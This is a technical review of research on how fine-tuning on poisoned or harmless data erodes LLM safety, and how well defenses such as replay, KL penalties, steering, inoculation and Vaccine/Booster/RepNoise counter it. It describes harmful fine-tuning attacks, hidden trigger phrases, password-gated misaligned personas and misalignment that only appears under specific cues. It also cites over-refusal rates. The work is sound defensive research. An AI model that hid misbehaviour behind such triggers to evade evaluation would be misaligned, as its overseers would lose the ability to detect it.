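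### Continual-learning methods on clean and poisoned data

Alssum and colleagues compared six continual-learning methods on Llama 2 7B. After teaching the base model to refuse harmful requests, they fine-tuned it on math problems, movie-review classification or Python code. In the poisoned versions of these datasets, a tenth of the data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers from BeaverTails. Methods that replay or otherwise use safety examples could use 250 for math and reviews and 500 for code. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three collections of harmful requests. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

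| Method | Math, clean | Math, 10% harmful | Reviews, clean | Reviews, 10% harmful | Code, clean | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 6.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 44.8 | – | 1.6 | – | 8.7 | – |
| Merging (MagMax) | 16.0 | – | 2.2 | – | 9.3 | – |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
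| Hidden-state matching | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Logit distillation | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Supervised replay (SafeInstr) | – | 5.8 | – | 6.4 | – | 7.2 |
| SafeLoRA | – | 24.4 | – | 72.4 | – | 35.5 |

Whether a defense's assumption held did not always predict whether the defense worked. EWC, which was designed to prevent forgetting, left an attack success rate of 44.8% after training on clean math problems. Logit distillation also assumes forgetting, but it kept the rate at 2.3% when 10% of the math data was harmful and at 4.8% when 30% was.

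Three other defenses against forgetting prevented nearly all the damage from the same clean data, so the EWC result is not evidence against the forgetting explanation. EWC more likely estimated poorly which weights mattered, since it uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and never updates it. Merging has a similar weakness. For each weight, MagMax keeps the larger of two changes from the base model, the one after safety training or the one after the user's training, but the size of a change doesn't show whether safety depends on it.

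Gradient projection did better on clean data than Yi and colleagues' measurements would suggest. They found almost no average conflict between the gradients of clean data and safety data, which would leave projection little to remove. But A-GEM recomputes the safety gradient during training, so it can respond to conflicts at individual steps and to directions that become dangerous only later. This fits the exception Springer and colleagues made for projections that keep tracking the sensitive directions.

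On poisoned data, projection lowered the attack success rate from 76.7% to 16.6%, which still let a good deal of harm through. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between the two objectives. The earlier calculation offers a more specific explanation, in which projection removes a share c² of the damage and c measures how well the stored prompts represent the harm. If we assume, very roughly, that the attack success rate is proportional to the damage, then projection removed 78% of it and c ≈ 0.89, so even fairly representative prompts would leave about a fifth of the damage.

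A-GEM also never repairs the damage that gets through, because it only blocks steps that would raise the safety loss. Logit distillation used the same number of stored examples, but it pulled the model back toward its old scores throughout training. SafeGrad combines projection with a similar pull, and in Yi and colleagues' tests it kept unsafe answers below 5% even when a quarter of the data was harmful. The tests used different models and data, but comparing them suggests that much of SafeGrad's protection came from the pull.

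### Why hidden-state matching collapsed

Hidden-state matching failed abruptly, with an attack success rate of 55.6% with 20% harmful math data and 59.9% with 30%, apparently because the training signal from the harmful data outweighed the penalty. However, the earlier calculation needs correcting because it assumed a fixed penalty for becoming compliant. Hidden-state matching computes its penalty on the user's own prompts, so a larger share of harmful prompts increases the penalty as well as the training signal toward compliance.

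Suppose compliance lowers the loss by G on each harmful example, and disturbs the hidden states by a on harmful prompts and by b on math prompts. If a share p of the data is harmful, training makes the change when

pG > β[pa + (1 − p)b].

With β = 1, G = 3, a = 1 and b = 0.3, the threshold is about 13%. If b were zero, p would cancel out, so the harmful share would make no difference. On this account, the penalty worked when 10% of the data were harmful only because complying with harmful requests would also have disturbed how the model processed math problems. Alssum and colleagues suggest instead that distillation becomes hard to optimize when the new data differ greatly from the data used to train the original model.

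The figures at 10% may also be unreliable. For hidden-state matching, the attack success rates on clean and poisoned data are the same to a tenth of a point on all three tasks, and the accuracy figures match exactly for math and reviews. Separate training runs on different data would be unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of results may be a copying error. If so, the collapse may have begun before 20%. The method was clearly weaker on two other models with poisoned math data, with attack success rates of 12.5% for Mistral and 11.1% for Gemma. Mistral's math accuracy also fell from 49.8% to 36.6%.

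### Why logit distillation held

Logit distillation also lowered the attack success rate on these models, from 83.7% with plain fine-tuning to 7.1% on Mistral, and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma. Math accuracy stayed within two points of plain fine-tuning or exceeded it.

One reason may be that the 250 stored prompts have influence out of proportion to their number. Three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of five take 3,000 steps. If each step replays even one stored prompt, the model trains on each stored prompt 12 times and each harmful example only three times. In the one-coordinate example, this corresponds to a large r, which keeps s = k/(k + r) low even when k grows.

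The stored prompts, the poisoned training prompts and the test questions were all openly harmful requests, so the model could hardly learn to refuse the stored ones while complying with the rest. The result therefore supports replay as a defense against data that train a model to comply with openly harmful requests. The test didn't cover data in which harmless requests get harmful answers.

After training on the poisoned math data with distillation, the model refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 3.0% under hidden-state matching and 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues do not give the aligned model's own rate, so some of this over-refusal may have been present before fine-tuning. With Lisa, the closest competitor, which also trains on safety data during fine-tuning, the model refused 18.0%.

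### Five defenses against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues tested defenses on harder data, which pair harmless requests with subtly harmful answers. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice. They asked the models unrelated questions and had a language model score each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They also measured harmful answers on the training topic, to check whether a defense had prevented the model from learning the training data.

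The table averages their results over the four datasets. "General chat" means they added 5% ordinary helpful conversation to the data, and "selected chat" means they chose these examples for their expected benefit. All columns except the last are for the 7B model.

| Defense | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Incoherent answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, training topic | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions, 32B model |
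|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Feature distance (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | – |
| General chat | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 5.2% |
| Selected chat | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 4.5% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 4.5% |

The KL penalty is a defense against forgetting, but on the 7B model it prevented far more emergent misalignment than inoculation prompting, which was designed for this kind of data. Inoculation did much better on the 32B model, perhaps because a larger model follows the instruction to be evil more fully. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

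As predicted, the KL penalty also blocked other learning. It nearly halved misaligned answers on the training topic, but this effect was not specific to harmful data. The penalty had a similar effect on a harmless task in which the researchers changed the meanings of the arithmetic operators. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers from between 0% and 1% to between 30% and 38%, depending on how they had swapped the symbols. With the KL penalty, the scores did not rise. The penalty did not hurt performance when the operators kept their usual meanings.

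That complete failure is more than a simple trade-off predicts. Suppose the aligned model is certain of the conventional answer, and q is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the new one. At the strength used in these tests, the total loss is about

−ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 1/1.1, or 91%. The penalty should therefore have left room for the new answer. The way it adds up over a whole answer, or the short training run, may explain the difference.

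The arithmetic task may also exaggerate the problem. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the KL penalty. The penalty may not have prevented this learning because Faroese reading comprehension is a new skill that doesn't contradict answers the model already gave with confidence.

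The feature-distance penalty had no measurable effect, even on the training topic or the redefined arithmetic, and varying its strength from 0.01 to 1 made almost no difference. It was probably too weak to constrain the model. Its failure is therefore little evidence against limiting changes in activations, and hidden-state matching did work on some of Alssum's data.

### What added chat data does

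The most practical result was that about 270 ordinary conversations removed most of the misalignment from unrelated questions. To select the most useful conversations, Kaczér and colleagues deliberately trained other models to be misaligned and compared their losses with the aligned model's. Leaving out a small constant, each conversation's score was

(loss under misaligned models − loss under aligned model) / loss under aligned model.

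If the aligned model's loss on a conversation is 1.0 and the misaligned models' average loss is 1.5, the score is 0.5. A conversation with equal losses scores zero and is of little use for training a model that is losing its alignment. The misaligned models had not been trained on the dataset under test, and selection still worked on insecure code when they had been trained only on bad advice.

Many of the top conversations were refusals. The researchers removed these because they made the model less coherent on ordinary questions. The remaining examples could hardly have restored forgotten refusals directly, but they could have kept the model's usual character active or taught it to confine the harmful behavior to the topic of the training data.

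Adding general chat doesn't require assuming a particular kind of harm, so, like replay, it fits both explanations. Selecting the conversations brings the method closer to a defense against learned harm, because someone has to produce misaligned models to choose them. Selection mattered more as the researchers added more data, because randomly chosen conversations made the 7B model increasingly incoherent and selected ones did not.

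Preventative steering was the most effective method on both models, but it seriously impaired reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. On school math problems, a 3B Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defense. With a weak evil vector it stayed at 66.0%, and with a strong one it fell to 38.3%. The vector may disrupt the model so much that it produces few good answers to strengthen, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the correct answers. The model still reached 91.0% with the inoculation instruction and 87.7% with the KL penalty.

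With added chat, the model gave few misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but it misbehaved on the training topic about as often as it did without a defense (see the training-topic column). This matches the two-context version of the one-coordinate example, which predicts low harm on prompts like the replayed ones and high harm on prompts like the user's. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because the customer's data still had their full effect. The result is less reassuring if the harmful behavior in that context is broader than the data.

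### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Dubiński and colleagues tested this possibility in April 2026, in the mixing experiment where insecure code made up only 20% of GPT-4o's training data. The model looked aligned on standard questions, but when asked to answer the same questions as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The questions had nothing to do with programming. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% with the code format.

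Raising the share of insecure code to 90% increased GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the code format only slightly, to 25.0%. The two-context example behaves similarly when little leaks between contexts. If k and r are the shares of harmful and harmless data and the leakage q is 0.01, raising k from 0.2 to 0.9 raises s_u only from 0.95 to 0.99. Diluting harmful data barely helps in the context where the model learned them, because the harmless data come from the other context. The example is too simple to predict results for individual questions, though. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, misalignment was more common at some intermediate mixes than at higher shares of insecure code.

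Harmless data that closely resemble the harmful data did not solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when someone asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when someone was bored on a fishing trip. The model had linked a broad change in character to fish and the sea, although the only harmful examples in the data were recipes.

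Dubiński and colleagues propose that a model can lower its training loss both by changing its general tendencies and by learning behavior tied to particular cues. Mixing in harmless data counteracts the general change but does not necessarily remove the behavior tied to cues. They note that Kaczér's best method also mixes data, so it could hide misalignment in the same way.

They did not test the KL penalty or preventative steering. These methods might leave less conditional misalignment, because they act on the user's own examples and both reduced harmful answers on the training topic in Kaczér's experiments. That reduction is only indirect evidence, since a model can give bad medical advice less often and still adopt a harmful character when a question resembles its medical training data.

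### Harmless training after the harmful data

A developer can also put the harmless training last. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterward, almost none of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. With the code format, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%.

This is small compared with the 22.3% after mixing. The one-coordinate example suggests why the order matters. In a mixed dataset, the harmful examples push s_u upward throughout training. Once they are gone, k is zero, and even weak leakage from the harmless context gradually pulls s_u down, so a model can forget learned harm just as it can forget safety. The experiments did not match the amounts of data, so part of the difference may come from the 10,000 conversations.

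Later safety training may work less well in more complicated settings. Dubiński and colleagues cite research at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the resulting misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks. The models' behavior depended on how closely the test resembled the safety training, which is the same problem as with replay.

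### Inoculation leaves a similar residue

Conditional misalignment also occurs with defenses that are not aimed at forgetting. Inoculation prompting is meant for data that teach a bad disposition, but it ties that disposition to an instruction in the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The model later gave misaligned answers under innocent system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same prompts did not make the original model or a model trained on secure code misbehave.

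In another case, the researchers trained a model on 90 answers that matched facts of Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without a system prompt, seven of them claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time, and one failed to suppress the persona at all. When the instruction was restored, the other nine claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring out the persona.

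Here inoculation made the persona stronger under its trigger than it had been without a defense, but the result depended heavily on the wording of the inoculation instruction. With another instruction, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original one.

The amount of residue also varies between models and datasets. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated an experiment that trained Qwen3 32B on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, and found misaligned answers in only 3 of 721 cases. This is consistent with the low rate that Dubiński's group had reported for innocent cues with this model. In a further comparison, the rates were equally low with ordinary inoculation and with the selective version, which leaves the instruction off some clean examples. Since there was almost no residue to reduce, the comparison cannot show whether the selective version prevents it.

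### What reduced the residue

One remedy is to have the model write its own training answers under the inoculation instruction. The model already gives such answers when instructed, so training on them should change it less. In Dubiński's trivia experiments, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers when the exact instruction was restored after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. With its own answers, harmless variants of the instruction no longer triggered any misalignment. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but did not help Qwen3 32B.

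Reasoning in the training data also seemed to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on another model's answers without reasoning. The rate fell to 3.1% when the answers came from a model that reasoned first and its reasoning was included. The researchers suggest that the reasoning explains why a wrong answer is appropriate, much as the educational requests explained the insecure code. But the rate was still only 6.3% when they removed the reasoning and left the empty markers around it, so most of the improvement came from something else, such as the format or the answers themselves.

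In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the inoculation instruction from triggering misalignment. They collected the answers that each inoculated model gave without the instruction, then trained the model to give the same answers with it. This brought misalignment under the instruction close to zero in two Qwen models and a Llama model. Paraphrases and indirect references to the instruction also lost most of their effect.

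The method resembles distillation, since it preserves behavior the model already has. It suits learned harm because its prompts come from the context where the harmful behavior appears. The developer must know that context, which is easier with inoculation because the developer wrote the instruction. With poisoned data from a customer, the trigger could be a format, a subject or a phrase that nobody thought to test.

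The tests were also small. Gautam and colleagues asked eight questions and collected five answers to each. A model that gave misaligned answers 5% of the time would still give 40 acceptable answers in a row about one time in eight. Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the trigger. If it doesn't, the method could spread the bad behavior.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to control the remaining misalignment instead of removing it. They made the inoculation instruction apply only when a password was present, and trained the model on clean examples with wrong passwords. A provider could then delete the password from users' requests. With the correct password, 50% to 77% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on which harmful advice the model had learned. With the inoculation instruction but no password, 2% to 15% of answers were still misaligned.

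The password concentrated the harmful behavior without fully containing it. Under an ordinary assistant prompt with no password, the rates were still 11.0% for models trained on financial advice, 2.7% for extreme-sports advice and 12.2% for medical advice. A simpler change was to replace some harmful answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones. Replacing half of them roughly halved the unwanted behavior under that instruction, while the model kept most of the behavior the developer wanted.

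### Repair with a single safety example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that safety training on a single example can restore refusals in models damaged by fine-tuning. They trained the models for ten passes on an exchange in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant briefly refuses. They used an algorithm to choose this example from 256 candidates, aiming to make the model answer harmful prompts as it had before fine-tuning without changing its answers on the user's fine-tuning task.

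The repair worked after identity-shifting data as well as after openly harmful and clean data. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Stage | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Before fine-tuning | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| Obedient identity | After fine-tuning | 84.5 | 81.8 | 90.3 |
| Obedient identity | After repair | 0.0 | 15.5 | 9.7 |
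| 100 harmful examples | After fine-tuning | 95.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 100 harmful examples | After repair | 0.0 | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| Clean dialogue summaries | After fine-tuning | 30.9 | 45.2 | 33.9 |
| Clean dialogue summaries | After repair | 0.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 |

All three models ended safer than they started, so the example did more than restore forgotten behavior, as supervised replay did for Mistral in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments. Performance on the customer's task barely changed. On the summaries, for instance, no model lost more than 0.3 points. Adding more safety examples made the models only slightly safer and began to reduce task performance.

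Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the safety gradient, which they decomposed into perpendicular directions. In Llama 3, the 20 strongest directions carried 92% of its squared length. The directions for one general refusal overlapped with those for the whole set of safety examples by 0.83 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. A single example can therefore push the model in much the same direction as hundreds would. Refusals about particular topics worked less well. After Llama 2 had trained on harmful examples, a general refusal lowered its rate of harmful responses from 95.2% to 0%, while a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%.

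The repair also worked against a hidden trigger. The researchers trained models to answer harmful requests when a certain phrase was present. Llama 3 did so 92.7% of the time before the repair and never afterward, although the repair example didn't contain the phrase. In this case, learning to refuse without the phrase evidently carried over to requests with it, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model keeps separate behavior for separate contexts.

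The difference from conditional misalignment may come from what the researchers measured. They tested the models only on openly harmful requests, so a stronger habit of refusing was enough to pass, with or without the trigger. That habit would not necessarily stop a model from giving bad medical advice or expressing malicious wishes in answer to a harmless question. The researchers also did not report whether the models trained on the obedient identity still described themselves as obedient, so the persona may have survived even if it no longer affected refusals. They did not measure over-refusal either, although general test scores stayed almost the same.

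The result confirms that safety training after fine-tuning fits both explanations, since training on one refusal worked about equally well after data that teach obedience and after data that contain nothing harmful. It also weakens the argument for learned compliance that a new identity should be harder to undo than forgetting, because the obedient identity was just as easy to undo as far as refusals are concerned.

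## Defenses against learned harm, tested on harmless data

Clean data should be the hardest case for a defense against learned harm. A content filter removes nothing from a clean dataset, so it can't prevent any safety loss the data causes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that the harmless examples that weaken safety can get past the toxicity detectors that catch openly harmful ones.

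The prediction is less obvious for methods that prepare the model before the customer's data arrive. These methods don't have to find anything in the data, but their success depends on whether fine-tuning damages the model the way their designers expected.

### Three ways to prepare a model for harmful data

Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise each change the model once, before a company fine-tunes it for customers, so the defense adds no extra cost per customer. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that Vaccine and Booster need careful tuning, because poor settings can make the defense fail or destabilize training.

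Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifted the model's internal activations on safety examples, and that the shift grew with the harmful share. They concluded that this drift is what breaks refusals. Vaccine therefore trains the model to give safe answers even when something disturbs its activations:

min_w max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} L_safe(w, ε).

Here L_safe is the loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers, ε is a disturbance added to the activations at every layer, and ρ is its maximum size. Each training step takes two passes. The first pass finds the most damaging disturbance, which at layer l is approximately

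ε_l = ρg_l/‖g‖,

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations and g joins the gradients of all layers. If a two-layer model has gradients of 3 and 4 and ρ is 2, the disturbances are 1.2 and 1.6. The second pass adds them and updates the weights to lower the loss. The method doubles the time per step but needs no harmful answers. It assumes only that drifting activations do the damage, so it could also help if clean data cause the same drift.

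Booster does need harmful answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, assume that training steps on harmful examples are what destroys safety, so during safety training they minimize

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)].

The first term, f, is the loss on safe answers, and h is the loss on harmful ones. The bracket measures how much one simulated harmful step would lower h. If the step would lower h from 3 to 2, the bracket is 1. At other weights, the same step might lower h only from 3 to 2.8, which makes the bracket 0.2. Training pushes the model toward weights with a smaller bracket. Each update uses three gradients: one for f, one for h at the current weights, and one for h after the simulated step.

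For a small α, the bracket is roughly α‖∇h‖, so Booster flattens the harmful loss h around the aligned model. This limits how far any small step can lower h, including a step on clean data, but such a step can still raise f. We therefore expect Booster to give some protection against clean data that move a model toward harmful answers, and little against data that only weaken its refusals.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that safety training leaves harmful abilities inside the model, where harmful fine-tuning can recover them. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information that such training would use. Its loss has three parts:

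L = L_harmless + αL_noise − βL_harmful.

The first part preserves performance on harmless text. The second pushes the activations for harmful text at every layer toward random noise. The third makes harmful answers less probable. The developer needs a set of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one.

Among defenses that harden a model before fine-tuning, Vaccine fits both explanations, but Booster and RepNoise fit learned harm better because they require examples of the harm. The table in the first section lists the whole group as fitting both.

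### How well they handle the data they were built for

After fine-tuning on movie reviews with 20% harmful data mixed in, Booster lowered a Llama 2 model's attack success rate from 61.7% to 25.5%. Booster needed enough harmful examples during safety training. In a separate test, the attack success rate was 54.0% when Huang and colleagues used 20 harmful examples and 5.1% when they used 50.

After a strong attack with 10,000 harmful examples, the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12 with RepNoise and 0.73 without it. RepNoise was much weaker against unfamiliar harm. The score was 0.06 after an attack with 100 examples from the collection used to build the defense, but 0.74 after an attack with 100 examples from another collection.

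Later tests of Booster were less favorable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched 40 training settings for each attack and kept the most harmful result that left general ability largely intact. Even with Booster's settings tuned, a full-strength harmful attack reached at least 0.82 on a similar scale. The tuned Booster did better against a weak attack with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps, lowering the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model.

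*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a 2026 workshop paper, found another problem with how researchers test Booster. Many tests have the model always choose its most probable next token, while deployed models usually choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If fine-tuning lowered the probability of a refusal from 95% to 55%, the test would still record a refusal every time, but users would often get something else. The paper reports this pattern in Booster after harmful fine-tuning, and a test on clean data could miss damage in the same way.

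### Early results on clean data

The first tests of Vaccine and Booster show little about whether they protect models fine-tuned on clean data, because the harmless tasks did almost no damage. After training on clean movie reviews, the attack success rate was 1.9% with Booster and 1.3% without it. With Vaccine, it was 42.4%, compared with 48.6% after standard safety training, but Vaccine's model started at 43.8%, so there was no loss to prevent. A model without any safety training had a rate of only 34.2% after the same reviews, which makes it doubtful that this test measured refusals well.

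RepNoise's 2024 results are more informative because they include two datasets that weakened the undefended model's safety. Rosati's group fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on the ten obedient-agent examples from 2023 and, separately, on Alpaca. GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | No defense, before | No defense, after | RepNoise, before | RepNoise, after |
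|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient identity | 1.02 | 4.2 | 1.03 | 3.4 |
| Alpaca | 1.02 | 1.68 | 1.16 | 2.13 |

RepNoise slightly reduced the harm from data that teach obedience but worsened the safety loss from ordinary data, as the sorting predicts. Rosati and colleagues count both results as successes because the safety loss on Alpaca was still small, but it was 0.97 points with the defense and 0.66 without. The comparison covers one old model, and RepNoise's performance varied a good deal with the random seed, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

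In another test, harmless training seemed to weaken the defense. An attack with 1,000 harmful examples normally gave the RepNoise model a harmfulness score of 0.08, but the score was 0.27 when the model had first been trained to turn Dutch and English news reports into structured data. Training on four similar tasks had no such effect. Still, a model can forget a defense stored in its weights, just as it can forget the refusals that the defense protects.

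With RepNoise, the model also answered fewer suspicious-looking but harmless prompts in full (71%, down from 88%), mostly because it gave more partial refusals.

### Conflicting results on medical and financial data

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, reports much larger failures. It compares defenses on completely harmless medical and financial data, starting from a model with a 4.5% attack success rate.

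| Defense | ASR after medical data | ASR after financial data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| Safety-aware probing (SAP) | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 9.5% | 78.5% |

Vaccine made both models less safe. SAP, which disturbs activations during fine-tuning to steer the weights away from harm, did worse than no defense on medical data and somewhat better on financial data. RepNoise did better than no defense on medical data and worse on financial data.

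The paper attributes the failures to the absence of harmful examples. Vaccine's disturbances follow the gradient of the task loss, and the paper argues that without harmful examples they push the model toward harmful behavior instead of away from it. SAP relies on a probe trained to recognize harm. The probe never activates on harmless data, so SAP's disturbances point in arbitrary directions.

This explanation doesn't match the original descriptions of the methods. Vaccine computes its disturbances on safety examples before the customer's data arrive. If the workshop researchers computed them on medical data during fine-tuning, they trained the model to give robust medical answers, with no refusals involved. The 99% figure would then be evidence against using Vaccine at that later stage, not against the original method.

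The published version of SAP doesn't wait for harmful data either. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, give it 50 safe and 50 harmful answers to harmful requests. At each step, the algorithm uses these to compute a small weight change ΔW that would make the model more harmful. It then looks for a disturbance V of the activations that makes

L_user(W + ΔW, V) − L_user(W, V)

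as large as possible, so that the harmful change would also hurt the customer's task. It computes the ordinary task gradient with V in place, updates the weights and discards V. Nothing in this procedure requires harmful examples in the customer's data.

Their results on harmless data contradict the workshop's. They also ran Vaccine and Booster in the same fine-tuning setting.

| Defense | ASR after Alpaca, average of three models | ASR after medical conversations, Llama 2 |
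|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| None | 37.4% | 27.3% |
| Vaccine | 29.2% | 26.1% |
| Booster | 27.6% | 24.4% |
| SAP | 23.1% | 20.8% |

All three defenses brought the rate below its starting value, so they did more than prevent a loss of safety. The medical conversations did no damage even without a defense, and Vaccine evidently didn't cause any there either.

Wu's group also offers a reason why a defense aimed at harm can work on clean data. When Llama 2 was trained only on Alpaca, its loss on harmful answers fell too. In many layers, the cosine between the step that helped the task and the direction toward harmful answers was above 0.3. Booster had earlier reported the opposite on movie reviews, where harmless training slightly raised the loss on harmful answers. A plausible explanation is that learning general instruction-following has more in common with answering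 harmful requests than learning to label reviews does, so training on instruction data would produce a shift toward harmful answers that the defense could counter.

TamperBench reports a result that neither explanation predicts. One defense, contrastive representation learning, trains a model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless text apart. It was meant for hostile attacks, but on Llama 3 8B the average harmfulness after those attacks was 0.85 with or without it. After harmless fine-tuning, the defense lowered the average from 0.35 to 0.26. The push from harmless data may be weak enough for a modest defense to resist.

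The workshop paper's own defense targets forgetting. It keeps the model's outputs close to those of a frozen aligned copy, even under the disturbance that would drive them furthest apart, and penalizes drift in the most vulnerable layers. With this defense, the attack success rate was 4.0% after fine-tuning on medical data and 2.0% after fine-tuning on financial data. These results support sorting defenses by whether they assume forgetting or learned compliance, but elastic weight consolidation also assumes forgetting and barely helped on the financial data.

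### Preventative steering on clean data

In the one-coordinate example, clean data exerted no pressure on the trait s, so adding a persona vector changed nothing. That was too simple. Good answers show an assistant without the trait, which amounts to a reward for s = 0. With a vector of strength α added during training, the loss becomes

(k/2)(s + α)²,

which is lowest at s = −α. Training should therefore push the trait below its starting level.

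Follow-up experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B fit this correction. Researchers trained the model on sound medical answers, and on answers it had written itself, with and without steering by vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Without steering, neither dataset made the model develop these traits. With steering, its sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their normal levels to about zero, while its evil score was already near zero and stayed there. The model's general knowledge hardly changed.

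The side effects were larger when the model had to learn something new. The researchers taught it 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each phrased in 20 ways. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level but left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector during use, instead of adding it during training, left accuracy at only 37%.

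A 14-point loss of accuracy may be acceptable only to some customers. Kaczér's group had found a worse side effect in reinforcement learning on harmless math problems, where even a weak evil vector eliminated the improvement. None of these tests measured refusals, so it's unknown whether steering preserves them when the training data are harmless.

The facts experiment also shows that harmless data can teach a bad trait. Every statement in the data was meant to be true, but the model had trouble distinguishing unfamiliar facts from invented ones. It apparently learned to make claims even when it had low confidence in them.

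### Harmless data that teach compliance

Safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data complicates this whole sorting, because it could come from either forgetting or learned compliance. It suggests forgetting because harmless data seems unable to reward harmful compliance. However, Wang and colleagues think that training a model to answer harmless prompts it would originally have refused teaches it to comply in general, and they tested this view in October 2026.

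The table compares their data with three other datasets. The second column gives the share of examples that Llama Guard, a content classifier, flagged as harmful. The other columns give average harmfulness scores, from 1 to 5, on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Flagged | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca | 0.6% | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
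| Obedient identity | 5.0% | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Harmless prompts chosen for initial refusal | 0.0% | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful | 100.0% | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The content audit flagged nothing in the harmless dataset that did by far the most damage. It did flag some of the identity-shifting examples, which had little effect on these newer models. The loss of safety was fairly specific. After training on the new data, the larger Llama model refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions, about the same as the 3.0% before training.

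A second experiment used four datasets of 100 examples, with identical answers but prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused at different rates before training.

| Prompts refused before training | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The model's harmfulness started at 1.01. It rose at every step as the initial refusal got stronger, though each figure comes from a single run, so the small increase in the middle may be noise. The answers were the same every time, so they can't explain the trend.

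The result is strong evidence that harmless data can train compliance, though forgetting could account for part of it. Answers to which the model assigns low probability produce larger gradients, so these examples may also have moved the weights further. Across one set of matrices, the resulting weight changes had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with those from openly harmful training, only slightly higher than the 0.11 for ordinary data.

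The experiment also doesn't show that most safety loss on clean data happens this way. The aligned model refused only about 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a random sample of 100 would contain roughly three refused prompts. That seems too few to explain the serious damage that Guo and colleagues found after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

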